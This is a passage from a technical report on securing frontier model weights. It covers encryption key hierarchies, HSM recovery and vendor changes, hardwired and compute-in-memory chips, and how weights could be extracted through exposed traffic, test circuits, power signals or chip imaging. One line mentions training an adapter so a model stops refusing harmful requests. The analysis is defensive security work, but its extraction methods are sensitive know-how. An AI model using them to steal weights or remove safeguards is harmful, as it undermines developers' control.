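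| Item | Size for Large 4 | Where it is | What a thief needs besides this to read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted shards | 1.05 TB | Any storage | The data keys |
| Wrapped data keys | 840 bytes | Beside the shards | The shards and the master key |
| Master key | 32 bytes | HSMs at two sites | The shards and the wrapped keys |
| Cards that restore the master key | A handful | Safes in different places | The shards, the wrapped keys, the recovery data and a suitable HSM |

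The weights can now leave the protected environment in encrypted form, like a sensitive but extractable key, and only the 32-byte master key stays inside.

### Losing the master key, or leaking it

If every copy of the master key is lost, the stored shards cannot be decrypted. Servers that are already running still have the weights in memory, so on today's NVIDIA GPUs the developer could run an approved program that encrypts them again under a new key. On a stricter device with no such program, the model would be lost when the last running server lost power.

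Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* describes a cloud service in which the customer holds an encrypted file that can rebuild the HSM. The customer should divide the keys to that file among several people, because Microsoft can't recover the file if the customer loses it. Microsoft recommends requiring at least three people to decrypt the file, keeping their keys offline in different places, and reviewing the arrangement every quarter.

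A leak of this file is worse. Microsoft warns that a thief might use it to create their own HSM and decrypt data with backups of the customer's keys. Microsoft therefore treats a lost file as compromised, and tells customers to decrypt everything and move to a new HSM with a new file. A developer could re-encrypt a terabyte of weights in minutes, but this would not protect shards that the thief had already copied. The developer should therefore restrict access to the encrypted shards, even though they are unreadable without the key.

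Old backups cause a similar problem after a routine change. When an Entrust customer replaces the administrator cards, the old cards still work with old copies of the recovery data, so Entrust recommends erasing the old cards immediately. A developer that changes its master key has to destroy the old one everywhere, including on backup devices. Destroying the key is also the quickest way to make every stored copy of a retired model unreadable.

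### When the hardware fails or changes

When an accelerator fails, the developer doesn't need to recover anything from it, because another server can request the keys and load the shards, usually within minutes. Approving each load is harder. If a thousand servers each reloaded the model once a month, two people would each have to sign about 33 approvals a day, and they would probably stop reading them. Approving a limited number of loads in advance for a named group of machines would be better. An intruder could use up the approved loads but couldn't send the keys to a machine outside the group.

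Firmware updates are harder because they change the measurements in the attestation. Fortanix says its product revokes the key and ends the workload on any deviation from the approved state, so an unprepared update would shut the service down. The developer has to approve the new measurements first, update the servers in batches, and then remove the old measurements so an attacker can't roll back to the flawed version.

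Updates that require a restart also conflict with RAND's condition that the key to the weights exist only inside the TEE, because the restart erases the key. A developer that followed the condition strictly would need a second TEE to hold the key during the restart, and the same arrangement could be used to move the key to another machine.

Sometimes no update can repair the chip. After researchers extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, a key service could no longer rely on attestations from that generation, so the developer would have to remove it from its list of approved hardware. The archived weights would be safe, but if all the servers were of that type, the service would stop. Managers would then be under pressure to make an exception, but a switch that turns off the attestation check would also help a thief. Running the model on two generations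 of hardware costs more but reduces that pressure.

Replacing hardware every few years should be easier if the shards don't depend on the chip. A developer should divide the weights by layer or by matrix and let each server distribute them among its GPUs, because the next generation may need four GPUs where this one needs eight. HSM makers plan for hardware replacement. Thales' *Cloning Keys Between Luna 6, Luna 7, and Luna Cloud HSM* describes moving keys from one generation to the next, and gradual upgrades in which both generations work side by side.

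If sealed devices held the only copies of the weights and passed them directly to their replacements, each old device would also have to recognise a replacement that didn't exist when it was made. Someone would need the authority to tell it which new devices to accept, and could use that authority to export the weights. Thales gives this authority to whoever holds the domain secret. On its older firmware, the owner couldn't change a partition's domain without erasing the keys in it. Since version 7.8.0, a partition can belong to up to three domains, which makes migration easier but also allows each key to be copied to more places.

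### Converting the weights to a new number format

New accelerators often run fastest with a number format that older ones lacked. Converting a model means reading every weight and writing out a new file, which a device limited to inference can't do. The developer therefore needs an approved conversion program that runs in a TEE.

The program that converts the weights for new hardware is unusually dangerous because its normal output is a complete copy of the model. A bandwidth cap can't block theft of that copy without also blocking the conversion. The safest rule is to let the program write only encrypted shards, using data keys that the HSM generated and wrapped under the existing master key. Neither the program nor its operator should be able to choose another key. Engineers can test the converted model by sending it prompts, so they don't need access to its weights.

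Rounding weights to fewer bits discards information, so the archive should hold the most precise version the developer might need again. A developer that archived only a four-bit version couldn't restore the lost precision for a later chip. A 16-bit version of a model the size of Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters, takes 2.1 TB.

### When the vendor leaves the market

The organisations that run the internet's domain name system, which translates names into addresses, had to change HSM vendors. The top of the system depends on one signing key, the root zone KSK. In April 2023, IANA announced in *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) that the maker of its HSMs was leaving the business without a successor product. IANA had chosen those HSMs partly because they were the only viable ones certified at the highest FIPS level, but they could not transfer the key to another vendor's device.

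IANA had planned to generate a new key that month for use from about 2025 to 2029. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, IANA made the key in 2023 but had to retire it because it would have outlived the support for its hardware. ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) set out a plan to generate another key on Thales HSMs and move the internet to it. The public half of that key appeared in the root zone in January 2025. NOG.fi, a network operators' group, lists its first use as 11 October 2026, three and a half years after IANA's announcement.

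ICANN chose Thales partly because the company is large and likely to stay in business. ICANN also noted that the new HSMs should last much longer than a key stays in use, so it can time a future hardware change to match a key change. A model's developer can't count on this, because the same weights may be worth keeping for longer than any vendor supports a device.

The developer can prepare by not relying on a single vendor's HSMs. It could split each data key into three shares, as in the example above, and wrap each share under a master key in a different vendor's HSM. Any two of the HSMs could re-encrypt their shares for an approved server, which would combine them. One vendor could then leave the market without destroying the model, and a hidden flaw in one vendor's product wouldn't expose it. This would also remove the single master key, though the developer would have to maintain three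 kinds of HSM.

The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, uses different suppliers for a narrower purpose, encrypting the links between facilities. Every link must have two network encryptors from different makers, one after the other. An eavesdropper has to defeat both, but the link stops if either fails. The standard lists backup arrangements for these encryptors as an open question.

### Carrying weights between buildings

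The SL5 Standard requires large transfers between weight enclaves to use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryptors in a row could protect a long-distance link against a state attacker.

With the key hierarchy above, the drive needs to carry only the shards and their wrapped keys. The destination HSM already has the master key, so anyone who steals the drive can't read the weights. The first transfer of the master key needs more care, and staff should carry it in a backup HSM, on a different day from the drive and with different couriers.

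To enforce the standard's two-person approvals, Thiergart and colleagues suggest either dividing a cryptographic secret between the two people or using approval software. Dividing the secret is more secure because neither person can decrypt with only their share, whereas an administrator might be able to bypass the approval software.

### Tying a copy to one device

A developer that sends its model to customers can make each copy work on only one machine. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes this for office servers and personal computers. The device registers by sending an attestation to the model vendor's licensing server. The vendor checks it and returns a licence containing the decryption key, encrypted so that only that device can use it. Another machine therefore cannot run the model, even with copies of the weight file and the licence.

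The proposal comes from two independent researchers, the first of whom has patents pending on several parts of their design. The design protects the key better than the weights. The devices they specify include computers whose only secure hardware is a TPM, a small chip that stores keys and can't run a model. On those computers, the decrypted weights would sit in ordinary memory, where the owner could read them. Binding the licence to a confidential GPU would avoid this, though the GPU's weaknesses would still limit the protection.

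Vinjam and Narukulla also suggest sending customers only the weights that change in an update. They estimate that this would cut the data sent by 95% to 98% if 2% to 5% of the weights change. Their estimate seems to leave out the record of which weights changed, which could nearly double the update's size. Even with that record, an update to Large 4 would be roughly 40 to 100 GB instead of 1.05 TB. The device would have to combine the update with the old weights and re-encrypt the result, so the vendor would need to approve the program that does this as carefully as a conversion program.

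A copy of the weights bound to one device needs no backup, because the vendor can issue another licence if the machine fails. The customer cannot recover the weights without the vendor, so a thief who breaks into the customer's offices cannot recover them either.

### What it costs to start again

Replacing a lost key can be slow, as the DNS root shows, but the new key does the same job. A developer that lost a model's weights would have to pay to train the model again, and the new weights wouldn't be the same. The new model would behave somewhat differently, so the developer would have to repeat its safety tests, and customers would have to check their software against it.

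Leaked weights also differ from leaked keys, since nobody can revoke a copied model. Apple could accept one kind of failure because it was easy to repair, but a model developer can't settle the trade-off between loss and leaks that way.

The developer needs a recovery path only for its archive of the weights. The devices that hold copies on public servers and customers' machines should have no function for passing the weights on, and the developer could even destroy the cards that would let someone change those devices' rules. For the archive, the developer should accept the inconvenience of a large quorum, at least two sites and more than one vendor. Before encrypting the first shard, it has to decide which copies will be recoverable. In Entrust's system, for example, an owner who creates a key without recovery data can't add it later, and one who creates the data can't securely remove it.

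## Weights built into silicon or computed in memory

A model on a customer's machine does not need a way to export its weights. One company and several research groups have designed chips that have no export function because the weights are part of the circuit instead of data in a memory. As in an HSM, the computation happens where the secret is stored, and the weights never cross a bus on which a host could request them.

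### How a wire can hold a weight

A chip factory, or foundry, builds a chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. It prints each layer with a photomask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. Every copy of an ordinary accelerator has the same patterns, whatever weights are later loaded onto it. In a hardwired chip, the weights determine the patterns of some layers.

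Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, describe one way to do this. (They are not the group that broke ArrowCloak.) Suppose the chip has to calculate:

y = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 3x₃ = 3(x₁ + x₃) + 5x₂

The chip has one small region for the weight 3 and another for the weight 5. Wires carry x₁ and x₃ to the region for 3 and x₂ to the region for 5, and the weights are stored only in this routing. Each region adds the numbers it receives and multiplies the sum by its weight. A four-bit weight can have only 16 values, so 16 regions replace the 2,880 multipliers that one output of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B would otherwise need.

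A GPU's copy engine can fetch a weight by its memory address. Weights in this design have no address, so neither the host nor the firmware has a command for reading them, and a software bug can't create one. RAND wanted the limits at SL5 to be in hardware, and this design does that about as strictly as anyone could.

### One working chip and two designs

The table compares the existing chip with the two most detailed research designs, Liu and colleagues' Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit (HNLPU) and the Immutable Tensor Architecture (ITA). *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes ITA for laptops and other personal devices. A smaller process number means finer features.

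| | Taalas HC1 | HNLPU | ITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Working chip | Layout and simulation | Simulation and a small prototype |
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-oss 120B | Llama 2 7B |
| Process | 6 nm | 5 nm | 28 nm |
| Silicon | One chip of 815 mm² | 16 chips of 827 mm² | 8 chips of 460 mm² |
| Where the weights are | Read-only memory that the photomasks fix | Four upper metal layers, with the embedding tables in HBM | Circuit logic and wiring |
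| Claim about security | None | None | Extraction costs over $50,000 instead of $2,000 |

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, launched its HC1 chip in February 2026. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), a single transistor both stores a four-bit weight and does the multiplication. Ordinary on-chip memory holds the KV cache. Taalas keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't confirm that the chip has no way to read the weights out.

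In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, who runs Taalas, reports that the company's HC1 chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for one user, nearly ten times the speed of the fastest competing system. Taalas made the measurement itself. The HC1's weights have only three or six bits each, which made the model somewhat worse than the same model on a GPU. Taalas calls the chip a technology demonstrator.

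Users of the HC1 can still change the length of text it handles and add LoRA adapters, which are small matrices that adjust the output of the fixed weights. AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine its technology with AMD's own GPUs (AMD, 2026). The German article *AMD-Aktie* (2026) reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November without giving a timetable for the first products.

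### How many chips a trillion weights need

At the HC1's density of 8 billion parameters per chip, a model the size of Large 4 would need:

1,050 billion ÷ 8 billion = 131.25, or 132 chips

| Design | Parameters per chip | Chips for 1.05 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion | 132 |
| Taalas's next generation, as planned | Up to 20 billion | 53 |
| HNLPU | 7.5 billion | 140 |
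| ITA | 0.4 to 0.9 billion | 1,200 to 2,700 |

Taalas told The Next Platform that models with trillions of parameters would need only a few tens of chips. At its own figure of 20 billion parameters per chip, that holds for one trillion parameters (50 chips) but not for several trillion. By comparison, four B200s can run the four-bit version of Large 4. The upper figure for the ITA is safer, because Li's estimated area for a chip with 1.1 billion parameters is slightly smaller than the area Li calculates for the weights alone.

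A server with ten HC1 cards draws 2.5 kW, so 132 cards would draw about 33 kW, which is too much heat for one small tamper-proof case. A single card draws about 200 W, only twice the maximum draw of a network HSM, so a model small enough for one card would be much easier to enclose.

Each of the 132 chips holds a different part of the model, so each needs its own photomasks for the weight layers, which makes the first copy very expensive. Liu and colleagues cut the cost by keeping 60 of their 70 mask layers the same on every chip. They still estimate $184 million to develop the 16-chip version of GPT-oss 120B, $44.3 million for each later change of weights, and $462 million for the first version of a trillion-parameter model. Their $38 million estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model is close to the $30 million that Taalas says it spent to reach the HC1.

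Liu and colleagues argue that this is still cheaper than GPUs. They estimate the initial cost at $186 million for a rack of eight HNLPU systems and $485 million for a cluster of 10,000 H100s. By their figures, one system would match 5,555 H100s, but this assumes that an H100 produces only 45 tokens a second. Asad and Grunseid's B200s averaged about 755 tokens a second each on a model almost twice as large. Even if an H100 were only a quarter as fast, about 1,300 would match one HNLPU system. At Liu and colleagues' prices, those H100s would cost about $64 million, including servers and buildings, which is a third of the cost of developing the HNLPU. Counting only the initial cost, hardwiring would pay off for a developer that needed the output of about three systems or more.

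### What still leaves the chip

Hardwired weights stay secret only if the chip does the rest of the calculation too. In the ITA, the chip multiplies by the weights, and the host's processor does the attention step. The host therefore receives two sets of intermediate results, called keys and values, from every layer. (It also needs a third set, the queries, which Li's traffic figures leave out.)

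This traffic, which Li's security analysis doesn't cover, exposes part of the model exactly. The host looks up each token's starting numbers itself, so it knows both the input and the output of the first layer. The matrix calculation that recovers weights from traffic on a GPU's links therefore works here without eavesdropping. Llama 2 7B uses 4,096 numbers per token, so 4,096 suitable tokens are enough to recover the first layer's key and value weights, about 34 million in total. Processing those tokens at 20 a second takes under four minutes.

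The later layers would take more work because their inputs stay on the chip. But the host supplies the attention result in each layer, so it can feed chosen numbers into the middle of the model and record what the next layer returns, which an ordinary API customer can't do.

The HNLPU does much better because its chips do the attention step, choose the next token and return only that token. Its weak point is the wiring between its 16 chips, for which Liu and colleagues describe no encryption. In the attention layers, each chip multiplies a slice of 720 numbers by its own block of weights and sends the result to its neighbours. Someone who tapped the links could solve for a chip's block of weights after about 720 tokens, which the system would process in three milliseconds at its claimed speed. The attention weights are under 1% of the model. The rest are in its experts, and would be far harder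 to recover because each expert fits on one chip and includes nonlinear steps.

Taalas plans to spread larger models over several cards through the server's ordinary PCIe connections. The host can usually see traffic on those connections, so Taalas would have to encrypt it or accept the same exposure.

Test circuits are another risk. Chip makers normally include circuits that set and read a chip's internal state so they can find manufacturing faults. If a test mode can feed the identity matrix into a layer and output the result, the output will be the layer's weights. Smartcard makers face the same problem and permanently disable their test circuits before delivery.

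A device in a customer's hands also has no account or quota to limit distillation. At 17,000 tokens a second, one HC1 could produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day for training another model. If the device accepts anyone's adapters, its owner can train one that makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. The chip should accept only adapters that the developer has signed.

### Arithmetic inside the memory cells

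Compute-in-memory chips also keep the weights where the arithmetic happens, but the developer can write the weights after manufacture. The weights sit in a grid of cells, called a crossbar. In a resistive cell, the weight is the cell's conductance, or how easily it lets current through. In a flash cell, it depends on the electrical charge trapped in the cell. The chip applies each input as a voltage to a row, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up on one wire:

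Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + … + GₙⱼVₙ

Here G is a cell's conductance, V is the voltage on its row, and I is the current in the column. A cell with a conductance of 50 microsiemens and an input of 0.2 volts contributes 10 microamps. The crossbar does a matrix multiplication in one step without moving any weights. Since conductance can't be negative, designers usually represent each weight as the difference between two cells' conductances.

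To write a weight, the chip applies a voltage pulse, measures the cell and repeats until the value is close enough. The chip must therefore be able to read its own cells. A designer could disable the reading circuits after the weights are written, but resistive cells drift, and Li notes that they need frequent recalibration. A chip that recalibrates itself must keep a way to measure its weights.

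The weights are also easy to read in principle. If the chip applies a voltage to one row and none to the others, the column currents give that row's weights. Their secrecy then depends on whether the chip can keep outsiders from choosing the inputs and seeing the raw currents, much as it does on a GPU.

The weights also remain in the cells when the power is off, whereas HBM loses its contents. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) proposes encrypting the weights with a key that the same crossbar generates from its manufacturing irregularities, a technique called a physically unclonable function. Another chip would produce a different key, so a copy of the encrypted weights would be useless there. But the chip still decrypts the weights to use them, so the method protects stored weights better than weights in use.

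Power measurements can reveal information about a model even if nobody can read the memory cells. If an attacker activates only one row, the chip's total current is proportional to the sum of the magnitudes of that row's weights. Measuring every row of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix this way gives only 4,096 sums for about 16.8 million weights, so it doesn't reveal the individual weights. In 2022, Cory Merkel found in experiments with small image classifiers that power use revealed sums of this kind, which made it easier to construct inputs that fool the network. The same year, Ziyu Wang, Wei Lu and colleagues showed in simulation that power traces could reveal a network's structure. Neither attack recovered the weights of a language model.

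Existing chips are too small to hold a model the size of Large 4. Mythic, an American company, announced a flash-based chip in 2021 that holds up to 80 million weights. Large 4 would need over 13,000 of these chips.

### The factory has the weights first

Blank compute-in-memory chips can leave the factory without any secrets. A hardwired chip can't, because the foundry needs the weights to make it.

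| Who | What they have | How the developer could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The weight file and the finished layout | Do the layout on the developer's own machines |
| Mask maker | The patterns that hold the weights | Use a trusted mask maker |
| Foundry | The masks, which it needs for repeat orders | Have the masks destroyed after the last order |
| Testing and packaging firms | Good chips and faulty ones | Count every chip and destroy the rejects |

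The weights are like a key that was generated elsewhere and imported into an HSM, with readable copies at several companies. Defective chips are an easily overlooked source of further copies. Li assumes that a wafer, the silicon disc on which a foundry makes many chips at once, holds 115 copies of a small model, of which 86 work. The wiring of the other 29 still contains nearly all the weights.

Liu and colleagues' design might let a developer keep the weights from the main foundry. Every chip has the same transistors and lower wiring, and the upper layers that hold the weights need only older printing equipment. A developer could buy unfinished wafers from a leading foundry and have a smaller, trusted factory add the last layers, an approach called split manufacturing. Liu and colleagues propose keeping prefabricated wafers to make updates cheaper, not for secrecy, and nobody has shown that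 their chip can be made in two factories. The developer would also have to trust the second factory instead of the first.

### What it costs to image a stolen chip

A laboratory that has a chip can remove its layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and use software to reconstruct the circuit. If the chip is hardwired, this reveals the model's weights because they are part of the circuit. On an ordinary accelerator it reveals only the chip's design, because the weights were in memory that loses its contents without power.

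Li estimates that this would take three to six months for a 28 nm chip, with equipment that costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. Those figures don't support the claim that the barrier is $50,000, which would pay for only five to ten days. If the thief rented the equipment throughout, the bill would be:

90 days × $5,000 = $450,000, up to 180 days × $10,000 = $1.8 million

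The barrier could therefore be higher than Li claims. But Li concedes that weights which never change produce repeatable power signals, and that an attacker with about $70,000 of measuring equipment might recover the weights from those signals. Masking the signals would add 10% to 20% to the chip's area and power use.

Nobody seems to have published the cost of extracting weights this way from a 5 or 6 nm chip. The small process size may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the HNLPU's weights are in upper metal layers whose wires are roughly 40 nm wide. The finer layers underneath are identical on every chip, so a thief would need to study them only once.

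The chip's dimensions allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to image the weights. The part of each HNLPU chip that holds weights covers 573 mm². With pixels 10 nm across, one layer takes 5.7 trillion pixels, so four layers of wiring and four of the connections between them take about 46 trillion. A microscope that records 20 million pixels a second would need 27 days for one chip and 14 months for all 16. At Li's rental prices, that would cost $2 million to $4 million. Removing the layers evenly, spoiled samples and image processing could raise the cost several times over, but a state or a rich competitor could still afford it for a model that cost $78 million or more to train.

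A stolen model still works with some wrong weights, whereas a signing key with a few unknown wrong bits is useless until the thief corrects them. Further training can also repair the model, and Brown and colleagues' compression experiments showed how much damage it can undo.

### Nothing to erase

An HSM counters this attack by overwriting its memory, but a hardwired chip has no memory to overwrite. Its case could detect an intruder and cut the power, but that would not remove the weights. In 2015 the research company PARC demonstrated a chip on stressed glass that shattered on command, but the broken pieces of a chip can still carry readable wiring.

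Li suggests that frontier models would need additional protection, such as secure boot and physically unclonable functions. Neither would stop an attacker from reading the weights by imaging the chip. Secure boot checks software, and the unique key from a physically unclonable function doesn't protect weights that are stored unencrypted in the metal.

Part of the model could stay erasable. Li describes a version that hardwires 60% to 70% of the parameters and keeps the rest in on-chip memory so that the developer can update them. The chip could erase that memory when it detects tampering. A thief would still have most of the model, though. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on partly sealed models showed that training can fill in the missing part well, at least when a public model of similar design exists.

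Someone could learn as much about the weights from a retired chip as from a stolen one. The developer couldn't just delete a key and would have to collect and destroy every device, which is unrealistic after selling thousands.

### Chips against new models

Taalas says it can turn a new model into working cards in two months, because only two metal layers change. If a developer replaced its model every three months, each set of chips would be up to date for only one month, compared with about ten if it replaced the model yearly.

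The HC1's model, Llama 3.1, was already outdated when the chip appeared. Hardwareluxx's *74-mal schneller als Nvidia* points out that the model came out in mid-2024 and that newer ones have replaced it. The Next Platform argues that the time between major releases is growing. Li gives a counterexample, the three months between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and recommends building weights into silicon for models that change every one to two years. Liu and colleagues assume yearly updates costing $44.3 million each.

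A fixed model is also harder to make safe. If users find a way to get dangerous answers from an ordinary model, its developer can retrain it and replace the weights file. The maker of a hardwired chip can add an adapter or an external filter, but the original weights remain in the device.

### Where hardwired weights make sense

Hardwiring suits a small model that changes rarely and runs on devices its developer doesn't control, such as cars, robots or medical instruments. Li names medical diagnosis and legal document analysis as uses with long update cycles. The whole model should fit on one chip, so that no activations cross exposed links, and the weights should be worth less than it costs to image them. A thief who images one chip can copy the weights without limit, so the developer should compare the imaging cost with the value of the whole model, not of one device.

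Such devices can instead keep the weights encrypted in ordinary memory and decrypt them only inside the processor. *Tessera* (2026) describes this design for the neural processors in small devices. It lets the developer update the model, the foundry never receives the weights, and a thief who images the unpowered chip finds only the circuits.

The design isn't ready for products. Its encryption hides the weights but doesn't detect changes to them, so someone with access to the memory could flip chosen bits and damage the model or make it misclassify particular inputs. *Tessera* proposes a tree of hashes, with its root in the chip's secure area, that would stop the transfer if any weight had changed, and treats this as the most urgent missing feature. It also leaves power and electromagnetic attacks out of its threat model.

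Encrypted memory is better for a developer that mainly wants secrecy, once a product offers it with those checks, because the developer can still change or withdraw the key. Hardwiring is better when speed and low power matter most and the developer could tolerate an eventual leak. Hardwiring is a poor choice for a closed frontier model because of the 132 chips, the copies at the factory and the lack of any way to erase the weights, even though its interface could be narrower than any GPU's.
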